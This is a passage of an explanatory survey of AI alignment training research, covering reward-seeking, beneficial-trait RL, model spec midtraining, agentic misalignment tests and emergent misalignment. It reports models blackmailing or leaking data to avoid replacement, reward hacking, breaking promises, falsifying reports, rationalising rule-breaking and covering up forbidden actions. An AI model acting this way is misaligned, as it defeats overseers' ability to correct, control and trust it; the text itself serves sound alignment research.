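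The solution to the RL objective suggests why. If two good responses start out equally probable and their scores differ by 1, then with $\beta=0.5$ the higher-scoring one ends up with 88% of their combined probability. SFT instead trains the model to match the mixture of responses in the demonstrations. Less variety does little harm in a summary, but it could matter to someone who wants ten different ideas for a story.

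### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Demonstrations and comparisons both become less reliable when a task is too hard for the people who supply them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this by using a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured how far the larger model surpassed its supervisor:

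$$\text{performance gap recovered}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong}-\text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

The strong ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the small model is right 60% of the time, the larger one reaches 70% when trained on the small model's labels, and the ceiling is 80%, the performance gap recovered is $(70-60)/(80-60)$, or one half.

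Larger models consistently outperformed their supervisors. GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when it was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, with an extra loss term that rewarded confident answers even where they contradicted the labels. But for predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, simple fine-tuning recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the supervisor and the larger model trained on correct labels. This is discouraging for RLHF, which depends on a reward model that makes such predictions.

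A student can surpass its supervisor when pretraining has already taught it most of the task and the supervisor's mistakes are hard to predict, because imitating those mistakes takes a more complicated rule than doing the task correctly. Human mistakes may be easier to imitate. For example, if raters always prefer a confident tone, a model can learn that preference as readily as a preference for accuracy. The measure requires correct labels to establish the ceiling, so nobody can calculate it for questions that people cannot answer.

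### Imitation versus reinforcement learning

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (January 2025) reported that reinforcement learning (RL) generalised to changed rules and images, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) tended to memorise the training rules. In one task, a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The RL runs started from models that had already had some SFT, because without it the models did not produce answers in a stable format. The paper therefore compared further SFT with RL that followed some SFT.

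Later work paid more attention to the training data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL usually generalises better in models that process both images and text, but tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT examples. A common form of RL already filters its data to some extent. It samples several responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If the responses are all right or all wrong, every difference is zero and the prompt has no effect. Training therefore depends on the prompts that the model sometimes gets right, whereas SFT imitates every demonstration, even those far beyond the model's ability.

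The source of the demonstrations also matters. According to earlier work that the 2026 paper cites, relatively small models can learn to reason better by imitating a stronger model's outputs than through RL. So imitation doesn't have to lead to memorisation, though RL still seems to generalise better from similar data. Most of this evidence comes from tasks with answers that a program can check, so it is of little help in judging whether honesty or caution carries over to new situations.

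### Beneficial-trait reinforcement learning

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Partly because of this, OpenAI tested in June 2026 whether good behaviour could spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm.

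A language model wrote conversations that tested each trait in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. In one, a user asks whether a medical study the model cited earlier is real. The criteria reward a response that retracts the claim and invents no new citations. People therefore guided the training mostly by choosing the traits and designing the dataset, which is far less work than writing thousands of demonstrations.

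These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise ordinary RL run. The baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on the ordinary data. On new conversations testing the same traits, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607.

The researchers then used 53 public and internal evaluations with different origins, formats and grading methods. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 44 of them, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Improvements were statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and declines were significant on three.

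In a harder test of generalisation, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations and declined significantly on one. Its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. The table shows four of these evaluations. Higher scores are better, so a higher score for reward hacking means less reward hacking.

| Non-health evaluation | Baseline | Trained on health conversations |
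|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 |
| Questions about alignment | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| General misalignment | 84.0 | 87.7 |

The gain on general misalignment was not statistically significant. In the opposite experiment, a model trained on trait conversations with no health or science content still improved on health evaluations.

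A further control tested whether exposure to the difficult situations in the conversations was enough. The researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the traits. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits improved seven. The improvement therefore came from the criteria for a good response.

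### How far the traits carried over

Some of the improvement could come from the trait-trained model refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused. Its scores on science questions and programming did not fall.

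Another possibility is that the model learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations were based on data from real use of OpenAI's products, which should make them harder to recognise. The model improved on 14 of these, but the average gain across all sixteen was only 3.6 points. The average for the other 37 works out at about 11.5 points. The sixteen may have been harder to improve on, but 3.6 points is probably a better guide to the effect in ordinary use than the overall average of 9.1.

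Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to make the models behave badly. A prompt telling the model to give poor medical advice lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt encouraging careful advice helped both models about equally. The trait-trained model also resisted later fine-tuning on bad medical advice better than a model that had had no RL, but this difference may be due to RL in general rather than the traits.

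Whether all this counts as out-of-distribution generalisation depends on what the evaluations measure. A test of truthfulness in conversations about medicine looks very different from a test for deception in programming, but part of the researchers' hypothesis is that one tendency towards honesty could improve both. Across many OpenAI models, however, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only about 0.11, so good behaviour is far from a single trait.

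Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce the results with open models and their own data. They succeeded with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which improved on new domains and alignment benchmarks and became harder to steer with harmful prompts. The effects were much weaker in other models. They suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough to improve those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

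### Reward-seeking

A model can also earn high rewards by working out what its grader, such as a reward model or a set of software tests, scores highly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They compare it to CoinRun, where running to the end of the level and going for the coin earned the same reward in training. Likewise, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what they intend is indistinguishable from one that does what the grader rewards.

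Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model might hack its reward by skipping difficult software tests out of a narrow habit, without representing the grader at all, while a reward-seeker might behave well because it expects good behaviour to score highly.

To separate the two possibilities, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides, in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If $f$ is a feature of the code, $G$ the grader and $D$ the users or developers, the measure is

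$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f\big(G\text{ prefers }f,\;D\text{ opposes }f\big)-\text{rate}_f\big(G\text{ opposes }f,\;D\text{ prefers }f\big)$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is the share of responses that contain $f$. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. The documents have to include an opposing preference, because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing. They described what each party preferred but not how AI models behave, so a model could not simply imitate them.

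The researchers tested this on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it usually identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model had also leaned towards the grader, and the training may not have fully overcome that.

### The o3 checkpoints

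Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from an RL run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints followed the grader more than the earlier ones, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the gap changed much less, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints had just become better at learning from the documents. The increase in following the grader was clear on short Python problems and on a coding task that involved a promise, but smaller and less consistent on coding tasks with a moral dilemma and on standard programming exercises.

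A second experiment studied honesty using the task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then could finish only by breaking the promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. At the early checkpoint, the first group broke the promise 40% of the time and the second group 24%. At the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 points to 78. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

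The late checkpoint was thus the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An ordinary evaluation under that belief would have ranked it better behaved, even though its honesty depended more on the grader.

These results come from one training run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the method with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The amount and kind of RL may matter. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-hacking training raised the average grader gap of the open model gpt-oss-120b from 33 to 86 points on one coding feature. The same kind of training raised the gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 to 15 points.

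Reward-seeking also makes the results on beneficial traits harder to interpret. A reward-seeking model will do well on tests of honesty if it predicts that a grader will check for honesty, and training on more such tests may only improve its predictions about graders. The gains on data from real use count against this explanation but do not rule it out. Measuring the grader gap of the trait-trained model would test it more directly.

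### Selection of traits during training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for quantifying the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Researchers can use it to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

The basic pressure can be written down for a simple case. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's responses involve reasoning about the grader. These earn an average reward of $R_1$, and the rest earn $R_0$. The overall average is $pR_1+(1-p)R_0$, and its derivative with respect to the log-odds of the trait, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is

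$$p(1-p)(R_1-R_0).$$

RL therefore makes the trait more common if responses with it get more reward than responses without it. If they get the same reward, RL doesn't directly make the trait more or less common. A rare trait also spreads slowly at first, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.01 when 1% of responses have the trait, compared with 0.25 when half do.

The variety of training environments (kinds of task, each with its own grader) may matter too, because what a model learns in one can carry over to others. Suppose there is enough computation for 1,000 updates, split evenly between environments. With one environment, a trick that works only there and a general skill, such as guessing what a grader checks, both get 1,000 updates. With 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 10. If an update to the general skill in one environment is worth half an update in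 every other, that skill gets the equivalent of $10\times(1+99\times0.5)=505$ updates in each.

An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, hypothesises that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely. It explores this with a toy model in which the habit of reasoning about the grader and the skill of doing it well can both transfer between environments. Even when reward-seeking started out very rare, enough variety made it dominant by the end of training. This required reward-seeking to have an advantage on average and to transfer at least as well as more specific skills. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at the task itself does not help a model that reasons about the grader. One reader objected that the toy model includes no penalty for learning an extra skill. If reasoning about the grader takes effort and adds little to solving the task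 directly, it may not spread.

### When variety helps and when it harms

Strategies other than reward-seeking also transfer well. Another reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic does, and in the OpenAI study, honesty and caution learned in conversations about health carried over to programming. Variety favours general strategies over narrow ones, but whether it favours the intended general strategy depends on the rewards.

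In CoinRun, the 2% of levels with a randomly placed coin helped because they rewarded finding the coin but not running to the end. Adding environments does not separate honesty from reward-seeking in this way. A reward-seeker with accurate beliefs about the grader gets as much reward as an honest model where the grader rewards honesty, and more where the grader makes mistakes. If 2% of the environments have graders that reward a convincing lie, only those environments distinguish the two strategies, and they favour reward-seeking.

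Reward-seeking differs from the other shortcuts because no choice of rewards can penalise a model for pursuing reward, unless the model is mistaken about what the grader will reward. By contrast, photographs of cows in deserts can correct a classifier that has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them. More accurate graders would remove the advantage that reward-seeking has over honesty, as would finding and correcting the environments that reward cheating, but neither would give honesty an advantage over reward-seeking.

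If honesty and reward-seeking earn the same reward, the model's starting point may determine which one RL strengthens. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the solution RL reaches depends on the strategies the model tries first. A strategy the model already uses often gets more practice, improves faster and then earns more reward. Pretraining and demonstrations could therefore influence the outcome of later RL, even if every grader is accurate.

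## Teaching a language model the reasons behind the behaviour

Developers can also try to influence how a model generalises by training it on written explanations of how it should behave and why. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a model spec (Anthropic calls its own a constitution), which states how their models should behave and often gives the reasons. A demonstration shows the right action in one case, but that action is often consistent with several principles. A stated reason could settle which principle the model applies to new cases.

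### Model spec midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a stage of training that supplies the reasons before the demonstrations:

1. The researchers write a model spec, and a language model generates a large, varied set of documents that discuss it.
2. The model in training learns to predict the text of these documents, just as it learned from web pages in pretraining.
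3. It then learns from demonstrations, which are conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec requires.

The second step is a form of synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers call it midtraining when it comes between pretraining and the demonstrations.

In a small experiment, every demonstration expressed a preference about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone with these tastes might care about affordability, favour American products or just like cream cheese. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, each on documents about one of the specs, then trained both on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability spec came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the other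 gave more pro-American answers to political questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly.

Both values predict the same cheese preferences, so the choice between them depends on the prior, as it did for the two rules for recognising huskies in imitative generalisation. Midtraining changes the prior. A network does not explicitly calculate with priors, but the comparison suggests that the method should work best when the demonstrations favour neither value.

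### Repeating the cheese experiment

Documents about American values might make a model more pro-American by themselves, whatever demonstrations follow. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated this direct effect from the one that Li and colleagues were interested in. Let $T(m,a)$ be how strongly a model expresses a value, where $m$ is 1 if it trained on the documents and $a$ is 1 if it trained on the cheese conversations. The interaction between the two is

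$$I=T(1,1)-T(0,1)-T(1,0)+T(0,0).$$

In an invented example, a model gives pro-American answers 30% of the time with neither kind of training, 45% with the documents alone, 35% with the cheese training alone and 60% with both. Then $I=0.60-0.35-0.45+0.30=0.10$. The documents add 15 percentage points without the cheese training and 25 with it, so they have changed what the model learns from that training.

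Some of the data and scoring code were not public, so Baines and colleagues reconstructed the experiment as closely as they could and ran it on six models.

| Model | Interaction, affordability | Interaction, America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

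Six of the twelve effects were clearly positive, one was borderline and five were not statistically significant. The direct effect of the documents was easier to detect. The figures for individual models are uncertain because they come from one training run per condition, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over four. Still, the cheese result seems to depend a good deal on the model.

### The agentic misalignment test

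An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as an email account. Agentic misalignment means that an agent acts unethically to protect itself or its goals. Anthropic introduced a test for this in 2025 and found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In Li and colleagues' version, the agent handles a company's email and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

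The demonstrations were much simpler than the test. Each was a single question and answer, with no tools. In the test, the agent had to work through long documents, came across the opportunity for misconduct unprompted, and could behave well only by accepting its own replacement.

The researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation for this experiment. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the argument that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. As a baseline, the researchers trained models only on demonstrations that included written reasoning, following a method called deliberative alignment.

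The table shows how often each model misbehaved. Baines and colleagues later retested the published models, and their figures are in the columns marked "repeat".

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Repeat | Qwen3-32B | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

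Midtraining made a large difference to Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, the demonstrations alone accounted for most of the improvement, and in the repeat test the documents lowered the rate by only another three points. The documents also worked when the demonstrations contained no written reasoning, and both models did better this way than with reasoning but no documents. This could be useful because developers often read a model's reasoning to look for signs of misconduct, and training on that reasoning could make it less informative.

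Li and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Midtraining helped at every size. Qwen3 needed about a tenth as many demonstrations with reasoning to reach the same result when it had been midtrained. But the version without midtraining caught up when given enough of them, and both came close to zero misconduct. A harder test might have shown a difference between the two. If not, the main benefit of the documents for a company with plenty of demonstrations would be lower cost.

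### Bare, explained and detailed rules

Companies disagree about how much a spec, the document describing how a model should behave, should explain. OpenAI's relies more on explicit rules than Anthropic's, which puts more weight on values and judgement. A model that has learned the purpose of a rule might apply it sensibly to a case the rule does not mention. But values can be vague, and a longer list of rules would cover more cases.

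Li and colleagues compared three specs based on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the values and reasons behind each, and the third divided each rule into many narrower ones. The second and third specs were equally long, and the amount of training data was the same for all three. Both longer specs led to less misconduct in the agentic test than the rules alone.

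Explanations had a clearer advantage against policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with detailed rules and 2% with explained rules. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that giving reasons for rules made little difference to a model's behaviour. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules. The first gave no reasons, the second said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third justified them by American interests, for example that the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust in American AI. When asked about their choices, the trained models gave the reasons they had been taught, but they behaved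 much alike on tests of misalignment and honesty.

This is weak evidence against explanations in general. The link between avoiding harm and national interest is indirect, and it would not help a model work out what counts as harm in a new case. Li and colleagues' spec explained how the reasoning that leads to misconduct goes wrong, which is directly relevant to the agentic test. The two studies suggest that a reason helps only if it is relevant to the decisions the model will face.

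### Refusals with and without reasons

Anthropic had meanwhile been trying to remove agentic misalignment from its own models. The main experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of cases on average across three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

To train the model on situations like those in the tests, the researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained the model on about 10,000 responses (30 million tokens) that avoided the unethical action. The misconduct rate fell only to 15%, even though every example showed the right behaviour in a near-copy of the test.

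They then generated new responses to such scenarios with extra instructions in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The researchers removed these instructions before training. The new responses avoided the same kinds of misconduct as the earlier ones but discussed the ethical reasons more. Training on them cut the rate to 3%, and increasing the data to about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

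The "reasoning" here is the explanation in the response, since these experiments did not use the model's separate thinking mode. As well as changing the amount of explanation, the instructions made the responses more transparent and more deferential to people, and these qualities may account for part of the improvement.

### Advice to people facing a dilemma

The same researchers also built a training set that looked much less like the test. In these conversations, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant has nothing at stake and no actions to take. In one, a security specialist for a power grid wants to let automated defences act more often without human approval. The assistant declines to recommend a threshold, asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse.

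Training on three million tokens of such advice reduced misconduct about as much as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies. The model trained on advice also did best overall, among the models compared, on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour.

Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The models differ in many other ways, so the experiment with advice is better evidence. Training on near-copies can make a test less informative without making the model much safer elsewhere.

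### What people wrote and what models wrote

People wrote very little of the training data in these experiments. Anthropic wrote the constitution, and its researchers wrote the instructions for generating and revising examples. They told Claude, for instance, that real users rarely introduce themselves by name and often write short, disorganised messages. Claude did most of the rest. To produce the advice:

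1. The researchers divided the constitution into sections that different prompts could address.
2. Claude invented situations in which a user wants help with a difficult problem.
3. It drafted the prompt for each conversation.
4. It reviewed and rewrote the prompt to make it better and more realistic.
5. It wrote a response, with temporary instructions to follow the constitution.
6. It compared the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit that section more closely.

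Leaving out the fourth step raised the misconduct rate from about 1% to 2%, which was within the margin of error. Leaving out the sixth raised it to 19%, close to the original 22%. Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote these responses and was trained on them. It could therefore already produce better answers when given the constitution, and training made it more likely to produce such answers without the constitution. Humans provided the standard for revising the answers.

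This is much cheaper than asking people to write demonstrations, but a generated dataset can teach things nobody intended. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* applied similar methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Each example in which the assistant asked for clarification of a vague question looked sensible, but after training on many of them, the model also asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?". The researchers then had a language model look for patterns that were too common across the dataset. They suspected that critique and rewriting mattered most, and advised developers on a budget to save their best model for that stage.

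Checking the documents also takes effort. For one experiment, Baines and colleagues generated 117,501 documents about a fictional set of rules. A language model drafted, criticised and rewrote each document, and another model checked whether it stated the rules correctly. After this check and some mechanical ones, 94,733 documents remained.

### Falling back on pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude's misconduct: safety training accidentally encouraged it, training for other abilities did, or safety training failed to cover the situations where it occurred. They favour the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. In a situation unlike those chats, the model may continue the text as its pretraining data would suggest, and that data includes many stories about an AI that turns against people.

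Three findings support this. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if part of its safety training applied only to the character called Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, even though the stories were not about blackmail and the later fine-tuning stayed the same. In a larger experiment, training on such stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

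The third finding is that mixing more varied exercises into training made performance on the agentic tests improve a little faster. The researchers took ordinary RL safety exercises, in which users make harmful requests, and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. Performance improved faster even though the tools were no use for the requests and the user's message stayed the same.

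These results make it plausible that gaps in safety training caused much of the problem. They do not rule out the other causes, because a remedy can work without undoing the original cause. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that misconduct kept falling during RL. But the exercises in that RL were aimed at harmlessness, so the decline does not show whether training for coding or other abilities had contributed to the problem.

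Models also recalled the constitution's content more accurately when they were trained on documents than when the researchers turned those documents into questions and answers. This may be because models learn most of their facts from documents in pretraining, while chat data mainly teaches them how to respond. However, knowing the constitution is only part of the aim. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. At Google DeepMind, early versions of the trained model could list the desired traits before they reliably acted on them in conversation.

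### Other explanations for the lower misconduct rates

A model might behave well in these tests because it recognises them as tests. The scenarios are contrived. In one, the agent finds evidence of an engineer's affair just as that engineer is about to shut it down. If training on alignment documents made models more suspicious of such coincidences, misconduct would fall more in the tests than in real use.

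Sonnet 4 could not have learned about this particular scenario in pretraining, which ended before Anthropic published the test. The comparison between datasets also counts against test recognition as the main explanation. Near-copies of the test should be the best way to learn what it looks like, yet training on refusals in near-copies improved behaviour much less than training on advice to users. But recognition could still account for some of the improvement, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal it. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

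Documents about alignment might also make the subject more prominent to a model, whatever they recommend. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares two copies of a model, one trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and the other on the same number about AIs that behave badly. After RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, both copies matched or beat a model trained without such documents on all the chat tests, and the copy trained on bad behaviour did best on one of them. The good examples therefore cannot explain all of the improvement. OpenAI suggests that greater prominence might help, but notes that the experiment did not control for whether the models recognised that they were being tested.

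This explanation fits the cheese experiment less well, because its two specs pushed models towards different values. It also cannot explain why rewriting the advice mattered so much when the subject stayed the same. OpenAI's documents described choices in fictional scenarios, and the model received no demonstrations of good behaviour or other safety training afterwards, so OpenAI's experiment did not test the combination that worked best for Li and colleagues.

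A model can also appear safer because it has become less capable. Google DeepMind found that synthetic data without any tool use could make a model worse at using tools. The model might then fail to blackmail someone only because it cannot send the email, and it may even invent a principled reason for not acting. Mixing in ordinary training data helped prevent this.

A reader of *model spec midtraining* on the forum LessWrong also suggested that a model that already knows it is an AI in training might treat the documents as a description of what its developers want to see, and play along. One of the researchers replied that models are normally trained on the documents before they learn to be assistants. But for the agentic test, the researchers gave the documents to already trained assistants to find out whether the method worked on finished models. The cheese experiment is less open to this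 objection because it began with models that had only been through pretraining.

### Rules that the demonstrations leave out

If a model can learn a principle from documents, it should also follow parts of that principle that no demonstration covers. Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading runs to crews. The clerk can follow a charter, which ignores cost, or choose the cheapest crew. The charter's procedure has seven clauses that can determine which crew gets a run. The documents included all seven, but the demonstrations used only five.

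The models learned those five perfectly, with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of these two clauses in the documents with general descriptions. So part of the gain came from examples in the documents rather than from description.

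The charter's clauses are fairly arbitrary; one breaks ties by how long each crew has waited since its last run. Understanding one clause does not help a model derive another, so the experiment tests how well a model applies rules it has learned about. It does not show whether a good reason can guide a model in a case that no rule covers. The improvement from advice to agentic tests is better evidence on that question.

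### Later training that conflicts with the spec

Experiments in the same invented world show how easily later examples can override the documents. Baines and colleagues first used 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. If GLM-4.5-Air's documents had described charter-following clerks, it then followed the charter in 90% of test cases where the two conflicted. When the researchers changed 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, to favour the cheapest crew, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

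Bayes' rule makes this less surprising. The other 8,028 demonstrations fit both principles, so all the examples that could distinguish them favoured the lowest price. If each such choice has a probability of 99% under the lowest-price principle and 1% under the other, 164 of them favour the lowest-price principle by a factor of $99^{164}$, or about $10^{327}$. No reasonable prior could outweigh that. A developer would still want a model to treat a few bad examples as mistakes, but these documents did not make it do so.

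Midtraining gave more protection in the agentic test. When 2% of the demonstrations contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 31% of cases if it had been midtrained on the documents and 65% if it had not. When 20% of the demonstrations contradicted the spec, the midtrained model misbehaved in 67% of cases, the same rate as the original model.

Whether the benefit of training on documents about a constitution lasts through RL depends on what the RL rewards. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit lasted through RL aimed at harmlessness. In OpenAI's experiment, which used no safety training, the documents made no clear difference to results on agentic tests after RL. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, compared with 60% for models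 trained on a constitution. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same.

The models trained on a constitution had also learned to argue that its rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". They did so in their reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference here, whereas Li and colleagues found that explanations reduced policy misuse. But Li and colleagues' demonstrations agreed with the spec, while the RL here rewarded breaking it, so finding excuses helped the models earn reward.

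In December 2026, Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey also mentioned cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Good results on the agentic misalignment test don't contradict this judgement, because the test covers only a few kinds of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues did not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its RL environments reward cheating.

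## Controlling which lesson fine-tuning teaches

Developers cannot always remove the training examples that teach a model to misbehave. The examples may be hard to recognise, or most of them may teach both a useful skill and a bad habit. Some methods therefore leave the flawed data in place and try to stop the model from learning the wrong lesson from it. Developers use model spec midtraining, by contrast, to explain the lesson a model should learn.

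### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which researchers discovered in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

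The same code did not have this effect when users in the training data requested insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant. An assistant that writes insecure code unasked could have a narrow habit or be generally malicious, and the training examples are consistent with both. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment occurs across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, but that researchers still disagree about why training on narrow data has such broad effects.

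One remedy is to add good examples to the fine-tuning data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared five defences in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* and got the best overall results by mixing in ordinary instruction-following examples. They chose examples to which an aligned model assigns a much higher probability than a misaligned one does.

Mixing good examples into the training data can also hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. It gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the system prompt required them to be formatted as a Python string. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave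 misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests from a user bored on a fishing trip, and to none from a user bored on a road trip.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) changes what the model can use while it learns. Some directions in a language model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes, correspond to recognisable concepts. CAFT removes unwanted concepts from the activations during fine-tuning. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the steps:

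1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the flawed data in the ordinary way.
2. Compare the copy's activations with the original model's on the same texts. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the differences vary most. Another option is a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once.
3. Have a person or a language model read the texts that activate each direction most strongly and judge whether it represents an unwanted concept.
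4. Fine-tune the original model on the same data while projecting the unwanted directions out of its activations.
5. Stop projecting once training is over.

For a single direction $v$ of length 1, the projection replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h'=h-(v^\top h)\,v.$$

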